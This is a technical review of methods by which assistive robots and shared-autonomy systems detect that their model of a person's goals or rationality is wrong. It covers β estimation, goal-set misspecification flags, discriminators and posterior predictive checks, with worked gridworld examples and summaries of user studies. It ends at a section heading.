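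In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculated how quickly a robot could detect that its model of a person was failing. The model predicted that a pedestrian in a bookstore would walk to the door, and the robot considered only β = 0 and β = 1. Starting with equal probabilities, the robot needed 0.9 to 2.72 seconds to become 90% sure of β = 0, depending on where the person started, even if the person moved in the way that exposed the mistake soonest. Detection took longer when the robot started with a higher probability on β = 1, and in cramped parts of the store, where every step the person could take was consistent with going to the door.

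The direction of the steps also matters in the running example. If the assistant considers only A and the same two values of β, it needs to see either two steps west or ten steps north to be 90% sure that β = 0. It would never reach 90% for the person who walks north, north, north, east, because β = 1 fits that pattern slightly better than β = 0. With a finer grid of values, it would find that a β of about 0.51 fits best.

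### Extensions from 2022 and 2026

Later work applied the method to more complex predictors and made it faster. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) added it to Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts how other cars will move. In this version, the robot uses the network's predictions unchanged at β = 1 and plans for a wider range of movements at lower values.

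They simulated two traffic scenes that are rare in the network's training data, with the robot's car approaching an intersection at 21 metres per second. In the first scene, another driver made a U-turn from the far lane. The car that estimated β detected the danger 52.46 metres before the stop line and stopped safely. A car without the estimate detected it at 10.49 metres and crashed despite braking as hard as it could. In the second scene, another driver ran a stop sign. The distances were 47.8 and 5.83 metres, and again only the car that estimated β avoided a crash.

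Nakamura and Bansal chose the minimum value of β by hand so that the car would behave safely in these two scenes, so the scenes don't test how well that value works elsewhere. In the U-turn scene, changing the minimum didn't affect how quickly the car's confidence in its predictions fell, but a higher minimum made that confidence slower to recover. A designer who wants an assistant to return to goal-directed help would have to consider both speeds.

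In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), the robot draws thousands of pairs of β and goal values from its joint belief and simulates a possible future path for each pair in parallel on a GPU. In a timing test with five β values and ten goals, it could update its predictions for one person about 125 times a second, up to 300 times faster than a plain Python version on a CPU.

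In experiments with real people, the system made 11 predictions a second for five people and 45 for two, with different planning software in each case. The robot averaged 0.7 metres per second with five people and reached 1.1 with two. There were some near misses, which the researchers attribute to tracking errors and a mismatch between the model and the people. They reset the belief to equal probabilities whenever a person left a goal. This helps the robot follow a change of destination, but in an assistant it would also discard any evidence that the set of goals was inadequate.

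All of these studies concern avoiding collisions with people, not helping them. Fisac and colleagues assumed that the person would not react to the robot, and a recording could not have reacted anyway. An assistant changes what the person does, sometimes by getting in the way, as in the gridworld failures, where the person stood waiting in front of a block. Fisac and colleagues' formula for scoring actions gives standing still the same score as walking straight towards the goal. An assistant using that formula would therefore raise its estimate of β when the person waited, although it should lower it.

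*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* estimates β from a person's pushes on a robot arm, and Zurek and colleagues estimate a separate β for each known goal in shared autonomy. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) instead estimate how many steps of reasoning the person uses about the robot. At the lowest level the person ignores the robot, and at each higher level they respond to a robot that reasons one level below them. The robot compares the movement predicted at each level with the actual movement, and turns the errors into probabilities over five levels.

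In a simulated balancing task, the robot responded to all five levels in proportion to their probabilities. Its accumulated cost was 40.1% lower than when it responded only to the most likely level, although the simulated person had to exert slightly more effort. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues assumed that the robot knew the task and built the simulated people from the same five levels. They also point out that the estimate cannot identify behaviour outside these levels, a weakness the goal posterior shares.

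### Shaky movement or a missing goal

The main objection to using β for detection is that a person can have a low β simply because they find it hard to move accurately. Suppose someone with a tremor is heading for A. In eight moves they step east four times, north twice, south once and west once. Their average utility is 3/8, which gives a β of about 0.79. The table compares them with the person walking north and with a steadier person who takes six steps east, one north and one south.

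| Person | Average utility | Best-fitting β | Posterior for A at that β | Fit compared with random movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking north, goal missing | 0.25 | 0.51 | 88.5% | 1.7 times as likely |
| Shaky, heading for A | 0.375 | 0.79 | 99.1% | 3.2 times as likely |
| Steady, heading for A | 0.75 | 1.95 | Over 99.99% | 158 times as likely |

The first two estimates are too close to tell apart after eight moves. They differ by only 0.28, while the standard error of β is about 0.5. The assistant would need to see more than 100 moves before the difference was twice the standard error. A threshold set to detect the missing goal would therefore often cut off goal-directed help for the shaky person, who may need it most.

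One remedy is to compare each person with their own usual β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured this by giving people known objectives and finding the β that best fit their behaviour. They tested the method with seven people who moved through a gridworld using deliberately slippery controls. The fitted β gave more accurate inferences from these demonstrations about what people wanted than a default of 1 did.

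Suppose the assistant has measured a usual β of 2 for one person and 0.79 for another. At β = 2, the expected average utility is 0.76, so an average of 0.25 over eight moves is about 3.2 standard deviations too low. At β = 0.79, it is only about 0.5 standard deviations too low. A personal baseline would let the assistant detect the missing goal quickly for the steady person and prevent many false alarms for the erratic one. But if the erratic person did want something unlisted, eight moves would give the assistant very little evidence of it.

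A baseline from one task may also fail to carry over to another. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with several systematic biases. The fitted β was similar across objectives for people who mostly ignored the long term. It varied much more for people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen, and using it for them gave no clear improvement over the default.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend choosing a lower β when its value is uncertain, because a value that is too high makes the robot overconfident about what the person wants. This is good advice for inferring goals, but a baseline that is too low would lead an assistant to mistake signs of a missing goal for the person's ordinary behaviour. The assistant may therefore need a deliberately low β for inferring goals and an unbiased estimate for its baseline.

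The pattern of errors contains information that β leaves out. For goal A, steps north and south have the same utility, so six steps north give the same β as three north and three south. But if the person were heading for A with random errors, all six sideways steps would go the same way only one time in 32. After 16 moves in the same pattern, with 12 steps north and none south, that probability falls to one in 2,048. The shaky person's three sideways steps, two north and one south, are unremarkable. Checking whether the errors lean in one direction would distinguish these two people much sooner than β alone.

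However, a consistent error can also be a habit. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. If the destination is known, the standard Boltzmann model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because it treats each departure from the best action as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign probabilities to whole policies, which are rules for what the person does in every situation, so their model can learn from the first four days that the person will probably take the longer route again.

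They tested this on data from people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and it predicted the players' actions much better than the standard model. But they assumed the objective was known. When it isn't, someone who keeps drifting north could have an unlisted goal, a faulty joystick or a habit of walking on that side. The assistant would need other evidence to tell which, such as whether the person drifts the same way when heading for a goal it has already confirmed.

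The baseline can also change over time, for example as a person gets tired. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes letting β depend on the situation as well as the person, so that the same person could have a lower β in a narrow doorway than in an open room. Lerner did not run the planned experiments with human data, so it is unclear how much this would help. If the baseline follows recent behaviour and the person pursues an unlisted goal for long enough, the baseline will fall until their actions look normal. It would be safer to update the baseline only from movements that end at a confirmed goal.

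### The scale of utility

An estimate of β can only be interpreted alongside the utilities used to fit it. In the Boltzmann formula, β and utility appear only as a product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged. If a step towards a goal were worth 2 instead of 1, and a step away −2, the best-fitting β for the person walking north would be about 0.26 instead of 0.51. So the β of 10 that Farhadi and colleagues fitted for BRACE does not mean that their participants were five times as rational as a person with β = 2 in this example.

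Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, analyse this problem for competitive two-player games. A careful player with little at stake can behave exactly like an erratic player with a lot at stake, so an observer cannot tell them apart from their actions alone. They therefore fix the overall size of the utilities in advance. If the chosen size is wrong by some factor, the estimate of rationality is also wrong, but the method still recovers the relative importance of what the players care about. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly notes that a person's rationality coefficient cannot be identified without a known reward function for calibration.

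To detect misfit, the assistant only needs to check whether β has fallen below the person's baseline. If it uses the same utilities for both estimates, an error in the utilities' overall scale cancels in the ratio of the two estimates. That error would still affect a fixed rule such as "fall back when β is below 1", and the rule would have to change whenever the designer rescaled the utilities.

The ratio does not help if the scale changes during the task. In the 2026 navigation paper's example, the utility depends on the squared distance to the goal. If the assistant measures that distance after each step, the utilities of a one-metre step towards the goal and a one-metre step away differ by 32 when the person is eight metres from it, but by only 8 when they are two metres from it. Someone who walked equally directly throughout would have an estimated β about four times higher at two metres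 than at eight. The assistant could mistake this for a change in how well its model fits. The designer can avoid this by giving equal progress towards a goal the same utility at any distance.

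## Testing whether any known goal explains the person

The goal posterior only ranks the listed goals, so the assistant needs a second test of whether the most likely one is good enough to act on. New systems still appear without such a test. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes a robot arm that sets its level of autonomy by the entropy of its belief about the person's goal. The arm cut the time people took to retrieve objects by at least 61% compared with two other methods, but its belief can have low entropy even when the person's goal is missing from the list. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports that existing shared-autonomy methods failed, and greatly frustrated their users, when the set of possible goals was wrong or unknown.

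### A flag for an inadequate goal set

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, from 2020, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed a simple test. The robot keeps a joint belief b over β and the goal, as in the previous section. For each goal on its list, it finds the most probable value of β. If that value is below a threshold ε for every goal, the robot raises a flag:

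arg max b(β | g) < ε for every g in the goal set

The maximum is over β. The rule applies to each goal separately, regardless of how it compares with the others, so a goal with a posterior of 99.97% can still fail.

Among the ten values of β used earlier, the most probable for the person walking north is 0.53 if the goal is A and 0.05, the lowest of the ten, if the goal is B. Both are below a threshold of 1, so the assistant would raise the flag. For the steady person heading for A, the most probable value is 1.7 if the goal is A. The assistant would not raise the flag for this person, because it does so only when the values for all goals are below the threshold.

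The right threshold depends on the scale of the utilities, and Bobu and colleagues suggest calibrating it on a few simulated paths. They also suggest that a robot working with a person should stop and ask for clarification when the test finds that no known goal explains the person's behavior. An assistant with an empowerment fallback could switch to empowerment instead.

In a test of how β behaves with real people, 12 participants guided a seven-jointed robot arm by hand. They moved the arm, which held a cup of coffee, from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, passing a laptop on the way. Each "goal" was a way of weighting efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. The robot considered 19 of these goals and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. The participants followed different instructions in each of four cases.

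| What people tried to do | Could the robot's model represent it? | Single demonstrations | All 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | High β for the right goal in 10 of 12 | Right goal, β around 1 |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β for every goal | Even more weight on the lowest β |
| The same, from another starting position | No, but some paths also avoided the laptop | High β for "avoid the laptop" on those paths, low β for every goal on the others | Low β, slightly higher for "avoid the laptop" |
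| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes, but it was hard to demonstrate | Several goals favoured, no clear peak | Right goal, fairly high β |

The first two cases came out as the researchers had predicted. But in the first case, two participants passed too close to the laptop, which was enough to lower the most probable β from about 100 for the best single demonstration to about 1 for all 12. A threshold that suits one careful demonstration could therefore be far too strict for a set of mixed quality.

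The third case is a missed detection. Some participants kept the cup away from their body along a path that also kept it away from the laptop, so the robot found a good but wrong explanation. The fourth case could produce a false alarm. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so in the ideal demonstration the cup dropped straight to the table and then moved along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked like a poor attempt at a goal the robot knew.

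The study shows how the beliefs changed, but not how often a flag with a fixed threshold would have been right. The robot also analysed complete demonstrations, whereas an assistant has to judge a person who is partway through a task.

### Giving control back when the fit is poor

Zurek and colleagues adapted the idea to partial paths in shared autonomy. They replace the utility of each action with a cost C for a whole path, such as the sum of the distances to the goal along the way, and assume that people choose cheaper paths more often:

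P(path | g, β) = exp(−β C(path, g)) / ∫ exp(−β C(path′, g))

The integral covers every path the person could have taken. To find the probability of the part seen so far, the robot adds up the probabilities of every way of finishing it. The result is an integral over the possible completions divided by an integral over all complete paths. Calculating either integral exactly is impractical for a robot arm, so Zurek and colleagues use Laplace's method, which approximates each one with a bell curve around the most probable path.

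The heights of the two bell curves, combined with the cost so far, give a factor of exp(−βE). Here E is the excess cost:

E = cost so far + cost of the best completion − cost of the best path from the start

The curves' widths give a second factor. In each dimension, a bell curve's width is proportional to 1/√β. A complete path has tk more dimensions than a completion, where t is the number of steps so far and k is the number of dimensions in each action. The second factor is therefore proportional to β to the power tk/2, and the logarithm of the likelihood is

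(tk/2) ln β − βE + a constant

Its slope is tk/(2β) − E. Setting the slope to zero gives the best-fitting β:

β̂ = tk / (2E)

The estimate is high when the person has wasted little effort per step. Dividing by the number of steps matters because even a good operator makes more small errors over a longer path.

Suppose a person has moved the robot's hand for 20 steps in three dimensions, so tk is 60. If their path has a cost 10 units higher than the best path to a known goal, β̂ is 3, and if the difference is 60 units, β̂ is 0.5. A perfect path would make the estimate infinite, so Zurek and colleagues add a constant λ to E, which amounts to assuming beforehand that low values of β are more likely. If λ were 10, β̂ would not exceed 1 until the seventh step, even on a perfect path.

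The robot calculates β̂ for every known goal, uses these values to find the most likely goal, and then sets its share of control from that goal's β̂:

robot's share = 1 − min(1, 1/β̂)

The robot's share is two thirds at β̂ = 3 and zero at any value up to 1, which gives the person full control. Unlike the belief-based rule described earlier, this one can leave the robot with no control even when the posterior for one goal is almost 1. But the threshold is fixed at β̂ = 1, so the designer has to scale the costs to suit it.

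Zurek and colleagues tested the rule with 11 people, who used a keyboard to control a simulated seven-jointed arm. They compared it with direct control without help and with a policy-blending method that used the distance rule described earlier. Participants saw a reference path before each task. The researchers measured effort by the number of key presses and error by the squared distance from the path.

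When the person was heading for a known goal, the confidence rule required less effort (p < .0001) and produced less error (p = .0013) than direct control, an advantage that a merely cautious rule would have lost. It performed about as well as policy blending.

The unknown tasks were reaching for an unlisted goal and pouring from a cup. Across both tasks, the confidence rule required less effort than policy blending (p = .0005) and produced less error (p = .005). Measured relative to direct control, its effort was worse by no more than 0.035 for reaching and 0.03 for pouring. This closeness is expected, since the rule gives the person full control when no known goal fits.

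Smoothness was a misleading measure in this study. Policy blending produced smoother movement in the pouring task, apparently because it forced people towards the wrong goal and stopped them from pouring at all. Participants' ratings were also less favourable than the error scores. On both unknown tasks, they gave low ratings for understanding and usefulness to every method that had not yet learned the new task, including the confidence rule, even though removing bad help made the work easier.

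### Comparing the person with their own past

An assistant can also test whether a person's behaviour is familiar without knowing their goal or the best way to reach it. In *SARI*, Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022) trained a discriminator, a small neural network that distinguishes behaviour like the person's past interactions from behaviour unlike them. They used recordings of earlier tasks as familiar examples and randomly deformed the recorded paths to create unfamiliar ones. During a task, the discriminator takes the robot's current position and the person's latest command as input. The more familiar the combination, the larger the robot's share of control.

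This test handles habits better than β does. If someone always takes a roundabout route to the fridge, β will be low because the route is inefficient, but the discriminator will classify the route as familiar. However, the discriminator may classify a direct path to a known goal as new if the person has never started from that position before.

In their first study, ten people used a joystick to reach for a notepad and a roll of tape. With both goals known, people needed about as much effort with SARI as with a Bayesian method that had the goals' positions, and less than with direct control. The researchers then illustrated how the Bayesian method fails when someone tries to open an unlisted drawer next to the notepad. The robot became highly confident that the notepad was the goal, and the person and the robot pulled against each other until the arm got stuck.

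A second study, with ten other participants, compared SARI with direct control and with Zurek and colleagues' method. The three tasks were dropping a lemon into a pan, pouring soup into the pan and stirring it. Participants first tried pouring when the robot knew only the lemon task, and stirring when it knew the other two. Each person attempted every task three times with each method, and the robot's share of control could not exceed 0.6.

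On the unknown tasks, Zurek and colleagues' method kept the robot's share of control close to the 0.6 maximum and made people slower (p < .001 for both tasks). The robot's average share was significantly lower with SARI (p < .001). The paper reports the same test statistic, t = 40.928, for pouring and stirring, which may be a copying error. On known tasks, people spent less of their time operating the controls with SARI than with either alternative, and SARI opposed their commands less often than Zurek and colleagues' method did. Nine of the ten participants preferred SARI.

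These results conflict with Zurek and colleagues' own study, in which the robot gave control back. Jonnavittula and colleagues implemented the method themselves, using cost functions learned from demonstrations, and did not establish why it failed. It may have failed because the learned costs were small numbers, which would make the excess cost small for every path and β̂ high whatever the person did. It may also have failed because the lemon and soup tasks both begin with carrying an object from the table to the middle of the same pan, so the known task explains a large part of the new one. Jonnavittula and colleagues' study is good evidence that a threshold that works for simple goals may not work for learned skills, but weaker evidence that discriminators are better in general.

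SARI also tolerated some unsteadiness in the person's commands. In simulations, it kept helping to open a familiar drawer as the researchers added noise. In a pilot with one disabled participant who uses a robot arm every day, its confidence on two known tasks stayed higher than that of Zurek and colleagues' method. The pilot included no unknown tasks, so it cannot show whether SARI would also have detected a missing goal for that person.

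### Checking the model's predictions

Statisticians have a more general test of whether a model fits, called the posterior predictive check. In *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996) argue that Bayesian analysis can be very misleading when the model is implausible, so it should include a check of whether the model fits the data. In one of their examples, a model of a brain scan, even the best-fitting image had a misfit score of about 30,000, when a score above about 23,000 was enough to reject the model.

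To run the check, an assistant draws a goal and a value of β from its current belief. It then simulates the same number of moves by a person with that goal and that β. It repeats this many times and compares the simulated moves with the real ones using a test statistic T, which is any number that it can calculate from a set of moves. The result is the posterior predictive p-value:

p = P(T(simulated moves) ≥ T(real moves) | real moves)

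A very small p means that the model would rarely produce behaviour as extreme as the person's.

In the running example, progress towards A would be a poor choice of T. Fitting β makes the predicted average progress equal to the observed average, so the model will look adequate even when the person is walking north. A better choice is the larger of the number of steps north and the number of steps south, because someone heading for A with random errors should make about equal numbers of each. This turns the earlier check for errors that lean one way into a formal test, and the designer doesn't have to know in advance which way an unlisted goal might lie.

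With β fixed at 2, the model would produce six or more steps in the same sideways direction about once in 16,000 sets of eight moves. Lowering β makes such a walk more likely, but the probability never exceeds 0.85%, even at β = 0. For simplicity, the next table uses the best-fitting β for A in each case instead of averaging over the whole belief.

| Person, after eight moves | Best-fitting β for A | p for the sideways steps |
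|---|---|---|
| Walking north, north, north, east | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| Alternating north and east | 1.10 | 9% |
| Shaky, heading for A | 0.79 | 83% |
| Steady, heading for A | 1.95 | 86% |

The shaky person, whose goal is on the list, has a lower β than the person alternating north and east, whose goal is not. The last column ranks them correctly. An assistant could therefore use the sideways steps to avoid some of the false alarms that a threshold on β would cause. But testing many statistics would bring false alarms back, because one of them would eventually look unusual by chance.

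Recent guides to simulation-based inference, in which researchers fit models by comparing simulations with data, recommend these checks but warn against relying on them alone. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) describes them as one of the few diagnostics that can reveal a misspecified simulator, but notes that inaccurate inference could also cause a failed check, and that passing is not enough to validate a model. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) explains that a belief concentrated entirely on the best-fitting value might pass perfectly. For an assistant, passing means that A could have produced the person's moves, but other goals, including ones missing from the list, might have produced them just as easily.

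*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that a failed check also gives little help with repairing the model. The six steps north show that A is a poor explanation, but not where the person will stop. The poor fit is enough to trigger a fallback that does not need a goal.

### Wrong goals that share the true path

All of these tests are weakest when a wrong goal explains most of the person's path. Someone who alternates north and east makes half the maximum possible progress towards A. Solving tanh(β/2) = 0.5 gives a β of about 1.1, just above a threshold of 1, so the assistant would not raise the flag. After eight moves, the posterior for A at that β is 99.98%, and the moves are about eight times as likely under A as under random movement. If the pattern continued, more observations would not change β, but they would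 make the predictive check more sensitive, with its p-value falling from 9% after eight moves to 0.9% after 16.

Even that check fails if the true goal lies directly beyond A. Suppose again that A is three steps to the east and the true goal is five. The first three steps are exactly what the model predicts for someone heading to A. If the person had walked to A before, a discriminator would also classify those steps as familiar. No test that uses only these moves can distinguish the two destinations.

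Evidence appears once the person passes A, but an estimate based on the whole path still includes the earlier steps that fitted well. One step past A, the best-fitting β is still 1.1. After the second step it falls to 0.41, but by then the person has arrived. If A were ten steps away instead of three, β would not fall below 1 until the person was four steps past it. Giving older evidence less weight, as Fisac and colleagues do, would shorten this delay. SARI's discriminator avoids it by using only the latest position and command.

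The harm from late detection depends on the kind of help. In one of Jonnavittula and colleagues' simulations, a robot that knew how to open a drawer assisted someone reaching for a cup that was unfamiliar to the robot. The two movements started similarly, and the person often needed less effort than without help. A robot that only adds to the person's movement may do no harm until the paths separate. An assistant that moves blocks could do harm much earlier, because if it is certain the goal is A, it has no reason to keep a block off the square two steps beyond A.

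*Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) measures this problem with worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps a person can take before revealing their goal. For A and the goal beyond it, the value is three. A designer cannot calculate it for a goal they have not thought of, but they could try every reachable position as a possible missing goal and find which ones a person could approach for the most steps while still appearing to pursue a known goal.

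A robot can fail to reach the right goal when two goals are in a line, even if both are on its list. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, used a search program to find situations where a widely used shared-autonomy method failed. The program varied the positions of two bottles and the errors in a simulated person's commands. When one bottle was behind the other in front of the robot, the arm sometimes never reached the right one, even though the person's commands were nearly ideal. The true goal must therefore be on the list for the robot to recognise it, but this may not be enough.

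Jonnavittula and colleagues calculated how the distance between a known goal g and a new goal g* affects the final error. In their simplest case, the robot moves along a line and has learned the person's past behaviour perfectly. When its share of control is below its maximum, the expected error eventually stays within

average robot's share × σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) × |g* − g|

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the amounts of noise in the person's past and current commands. The average share falls quickly as the goals move apart, because the person's commands look less familiar. If both noise levels are one metre, the limit is about 1 centimetre for goals 10 centimetres apart, 12 centimetres for goals 1.4 metres apart, and 1 millimetre for goals 5 metres apart. The worst new goal is near enough to a known one to look familiar but far enough away for the mistake to matter. The errors in their simulations were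 close to this limit.

A longer goal list makes such near fits more common. Suppose people walk in straight lines, and the assistant measures their progress towards a distant goal as a fraction of the maximum possible. With goals only to the east and west, someone walking north makes no progress towards either. With goals in four evenly spaced directions, everyone makes at least 71% of the maximum progress towards one of them, and with eight directions at least 92%. A threshold strict enough to catch a shortfall of 8% would also raise false alarms for people walking slightly unsteadily towards a listed goal. Yet after ten metres, someone walking midway between two of the eight directions would be almost four metres from where the assistant expected them.

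With a large enough set of hypotheses, some hypothesis can explain almost any single demonstration, which Bobu and colleagues consider the biggest limitation of their method. They argue that the robot then needs many varied observations, since a wrong goal that explains one of them is unlikely to explain them all. A person carrying one cup across a room may not provide that variety.

The problem is becoming more relevant as systems build their own goal lists. *GUIDER* (2026) infers, without a fixed list, which object a person wants to grasp, and assigns a probability to every feasible grasp. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use a language model to propose new goals as a task proceeds. Their system also tests whether any of the goals fits by measuring the angle between the person's command and the movement that would help with each goal. If the angle is more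 than 90 degrees for every goal (a cosine below 0), the robot gives back full control.

This test is much weaker than a threshold on β. With A to the east and B to the west, it could never detect a missing goal, because any direction is within a right angle of at least one goal. The person who walks three steps north for each step east has an average cosine of 0.25 with A. The system also caps the probability of any goal at 0.95 to guard against overconfidence, but it starts helping at 0.8, so the cap would not stop it from helping with A.

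Its main protection in such a case is that the robot's share of control is never more than 0.1, so the person can always override it. In a study with 12 people, 11 preferred this system to direct control and two other assistance methods. People took about as long to finish the tasks as they did with direct control, but they spent less of that time operating the joystick. Fu and colleagues compared complete systems, so the study does not show how often the test for a missing goal gave control back, or how often it should have.

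## Reading corrections, resistance and silence

The tests so far are based on how a person pursues a goal. When an assistant helps with the wrong goal, the person usually also gives corrective input, which is anything they do to oppose, undo or redirect the assistant. They might push a robot arm away, undo the assistant's last action or tell it to stop. A correction can expose a mistake before the person's path does. For example, someone walking to a goal directly beyond A looks the same as someone walking to A, until the assistant tries to make them stop at A and they resist.

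### The wasted effort in a push

Besides their flag for an inadequate goal set, Bobu and colleagues developed a way to judge a single push on a robot arm during a task. A goal is again a set of weights on features of the path, such as a cup's distance from the table. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and calculates the features of the bent path. It then searches for the smallest push that would have produced the same features. If the person pushed much harder than that, they were probably trying to change something the features leave out.

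To turn wasted effort into an estimate of β, Bobu and colleagues assume that the person first decides which features the path should have. The person then chooses among the pushes that would achieve them, and smaller pushes are more likely. With the same kind of approximation that Zurek and colleagues used for partial paths, the logarithm of the likelihood is

(k/2) ln β − βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + a constant

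Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push with the same effect on the known features, and ‖u‖² is the squared size of a push. The number of dimensions in a push is k, and λ sets how heavily the model counts effort. Setting the slope to zero gives

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

This has the same form as the estimate for partial paths, with wasted effort in place of excess cost. The robot can calculate it without knowing the person's goal.

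Suppose the robot represents only the cup's height above the table, a push has three dimensions, and λ is 1. One person wants the cup lower and pushes it 3 units down and half a unit sideways. The smallest push with the same effect on height is 3 units down, so the wasted effort is 9.25 − 9 = 0.25, and β̂ is 6. Another person wants the cup further from their body, which the robot doesn't represent, and pushes it 3 units sideways and 1 unit down. The smallest push with the same effect on height is 1 unit down, so the wasted effort is 10 − 1 = 9, and β̂ is 0.17.

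The formula is less reliable for people who push gently. If the second person pushed in the same direction with a tenth of the force, β̂ would be 17, higher than for the first person. They would still waste nine tenths of their squared effort, but the formula depends on the absolute amount wasted. For users with weak arms, a designer might do better to use the share wasted.

The robot converts β̂ into a probability that its features can explain the push. Bobu and colleagues collected pushes from people whose instructions they knew, then fitted one distribution of β̂ to the explained pushes and another to the unexplained ones. Bayes' rule, starting from equal probabilities, then gives the probability that a new push belongs to either group. The robot uses this probability to damp its learning:

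new weights = old weights − η w (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

w = P(explained | β̂) L₁ / [P(explained | β̂) L₁ + P(unexplained | β̂) L₀]

The step size is η. L₁ is the likelihood of the bent path's features if the push is explained, and L₀ is their likelihood if it is unexplained. The robot learns as much from the push as earlier methods would when w is 1, and hardly changes its weights when w is near 0.

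Bobu and colleagues use a bell curve for L₀, centred on the features of the planned path. The designer has to choose its width carefully, because an extremely wide or extremely narrow curve makes L₀ almost zero. That brings w back to 1, so the robot would learn from every push.

### Trials with people pushing a robot arm

In the first trial, 12 people each corrected the arm's distance from the table, its distance from their body or the angle of the cup. They pushed the arm once per run, and it did not learn from the push. The researchers then analysed the recordings several times, each with a different set of features known to the robot, so the same push could be explained in one analysis and unexplained in another. The estimate β̂ was significantly higher for explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = .0017).

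This is a difference in averages, not an error rate for a single push. Unexplained pushes gave values close to zero, but the values for explained pushes varied widely, depending on how well people pushed. A low value could therefore come from a clumsy correction of something the robot knew about. The unexplained pushes also noticeably changed the known features, so a robot that learned fully from every push would have learned something false.

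In the second trial, the robot learned during the task. Another 12 people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high above the table in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. The robot's features included what the person had to correct in only one task of each pair. Participants first saw the path they were supposed to teach. Each person tried both the damped and the full update without knowing how either worked.

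The researchers measured regret, the gap between the features of the path the person was teaching and those of the path the robot took. Regret was lower with the damped update when the robot's features could not explain the corrections (p = .001), but did not differ significantly when they could (p = .9991). With the damped update, the robot's weights also changed less during the tasks with unexplained corrections (p = .0025), which suggests that it was no longer switching between false conclusions.

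Participants noticed less unintended learning with the damped update (p = .0046), as measured by their ratings of statements such as "I had to undo corrections that I gave the robot." But they did not find the robot significantly better at completing the task as they wanted (p = .348) or at understanding how they wanted it done (p = .46). Damping kept the robot from making false inferences about the cup's height, but it could not teach the robot that the cup should be upright.

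### Dismissing a correction or yielding to it

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop to ask for clarification. They also suggest that an assistive robot that works close to a person and is occasionally pushed could dismiss any correction it cannot explain and carry on with its planned task. This is reasonable if someone has brushed against the arm by accident and the plan is right. But it is a bad rule when the person's goal is missing from the robot's model, because the robot is most likely to dismiss that person's corrections.

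The robot has to decide both what to learn from a push and what to do next. An unexplained push is poor evidence about the known weights, so the robot should leave those weights unchanged, and the second trial supports this. But the push is also evidence against the robot's plan, and if the robot carried on, it would keep overriding the person. The trial did not test a change of plan, since the robot pursued its current plan under both updates.

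A robot that is overriding someone should yield first and ask afterwards. A question is useful if the person can answer easily and the task can safely pause, but it does not help much while the robot's arm is still pulling the other way. Someone steering with a joystick may also have no way to name a goal that is missing from the robot's list of possible goals.

Dismissing each push also prevents the robot from accumulating evidence. Suppose a push looks unexplained 20% of the time when the person's goal is on the list and 80% of the time when it is missing, and that the goal is missing in 5% of tasks. After one unexplained push, the probability that the goal is missing is 17%, which might not justify a fallback. If the pushes are independent, the probability rises to 46% after two and 77% after three. A robot that judged each push separately would stay at 17% however often the person pushed.

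### Checking a model against a person's orders

The check that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which a robot obeys orders for a trial period while testing its model, does add up evidence. For each of the first B orders on its own, the robot finds the preferences that would make the order most likely, and checks whether acting on those preferences would mean carrying out the order. It then calculates

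share = (number of orders it would have carried out) / B

If the share is below 1 − ε, for a small ε, the robot concludes that its model is probably wrong and keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimate of what the person wants, based on all the orders so far.

The share should be close to 1 because Milli and colleagues proved that a robot using this kind of fit will follow a first order whenever some preferences in its model would make the ordered action best. An order counts against the model only if no such preferences exist. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, adding the check improved the robot's performance when its model lacked relevant features and left it unchanged when the model had them all.

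Suppose each step in the running example is an order, and the list contains only A to the east and B to the west. The robot would have carried out two of the eight orders (25%) from the person walking north, 62.5% of those from the shaky person heading for A, and 75% of those from the steady one. With a strict ε of 0.1, all three cases would fail. With an ε of 0.5, only the person walking north would.

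If the designer adds goals to the north and south, the share rises to 100% for everyone, including someone heading north-east to an unlisted goal. Some listed goal explains each step, although no single goal explains them all. The same problem affects Milli and colleagues' simulations, which had ten actions and ten features. When a model describes ten randomly generated actions by nine features, every action is best for some set of preferences, so a robot whose model lacks one feature would almost always pass the check. The check is therefore better at detecting a very incomplete model than one missing a single goal.

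In a rich model, the check avoids one problem with a threshold on β. An unsteady person's bad orders do not cause a false alarm as long as each order, taken by itself, would make sense under some set of preferences.

### When resistance has no effect

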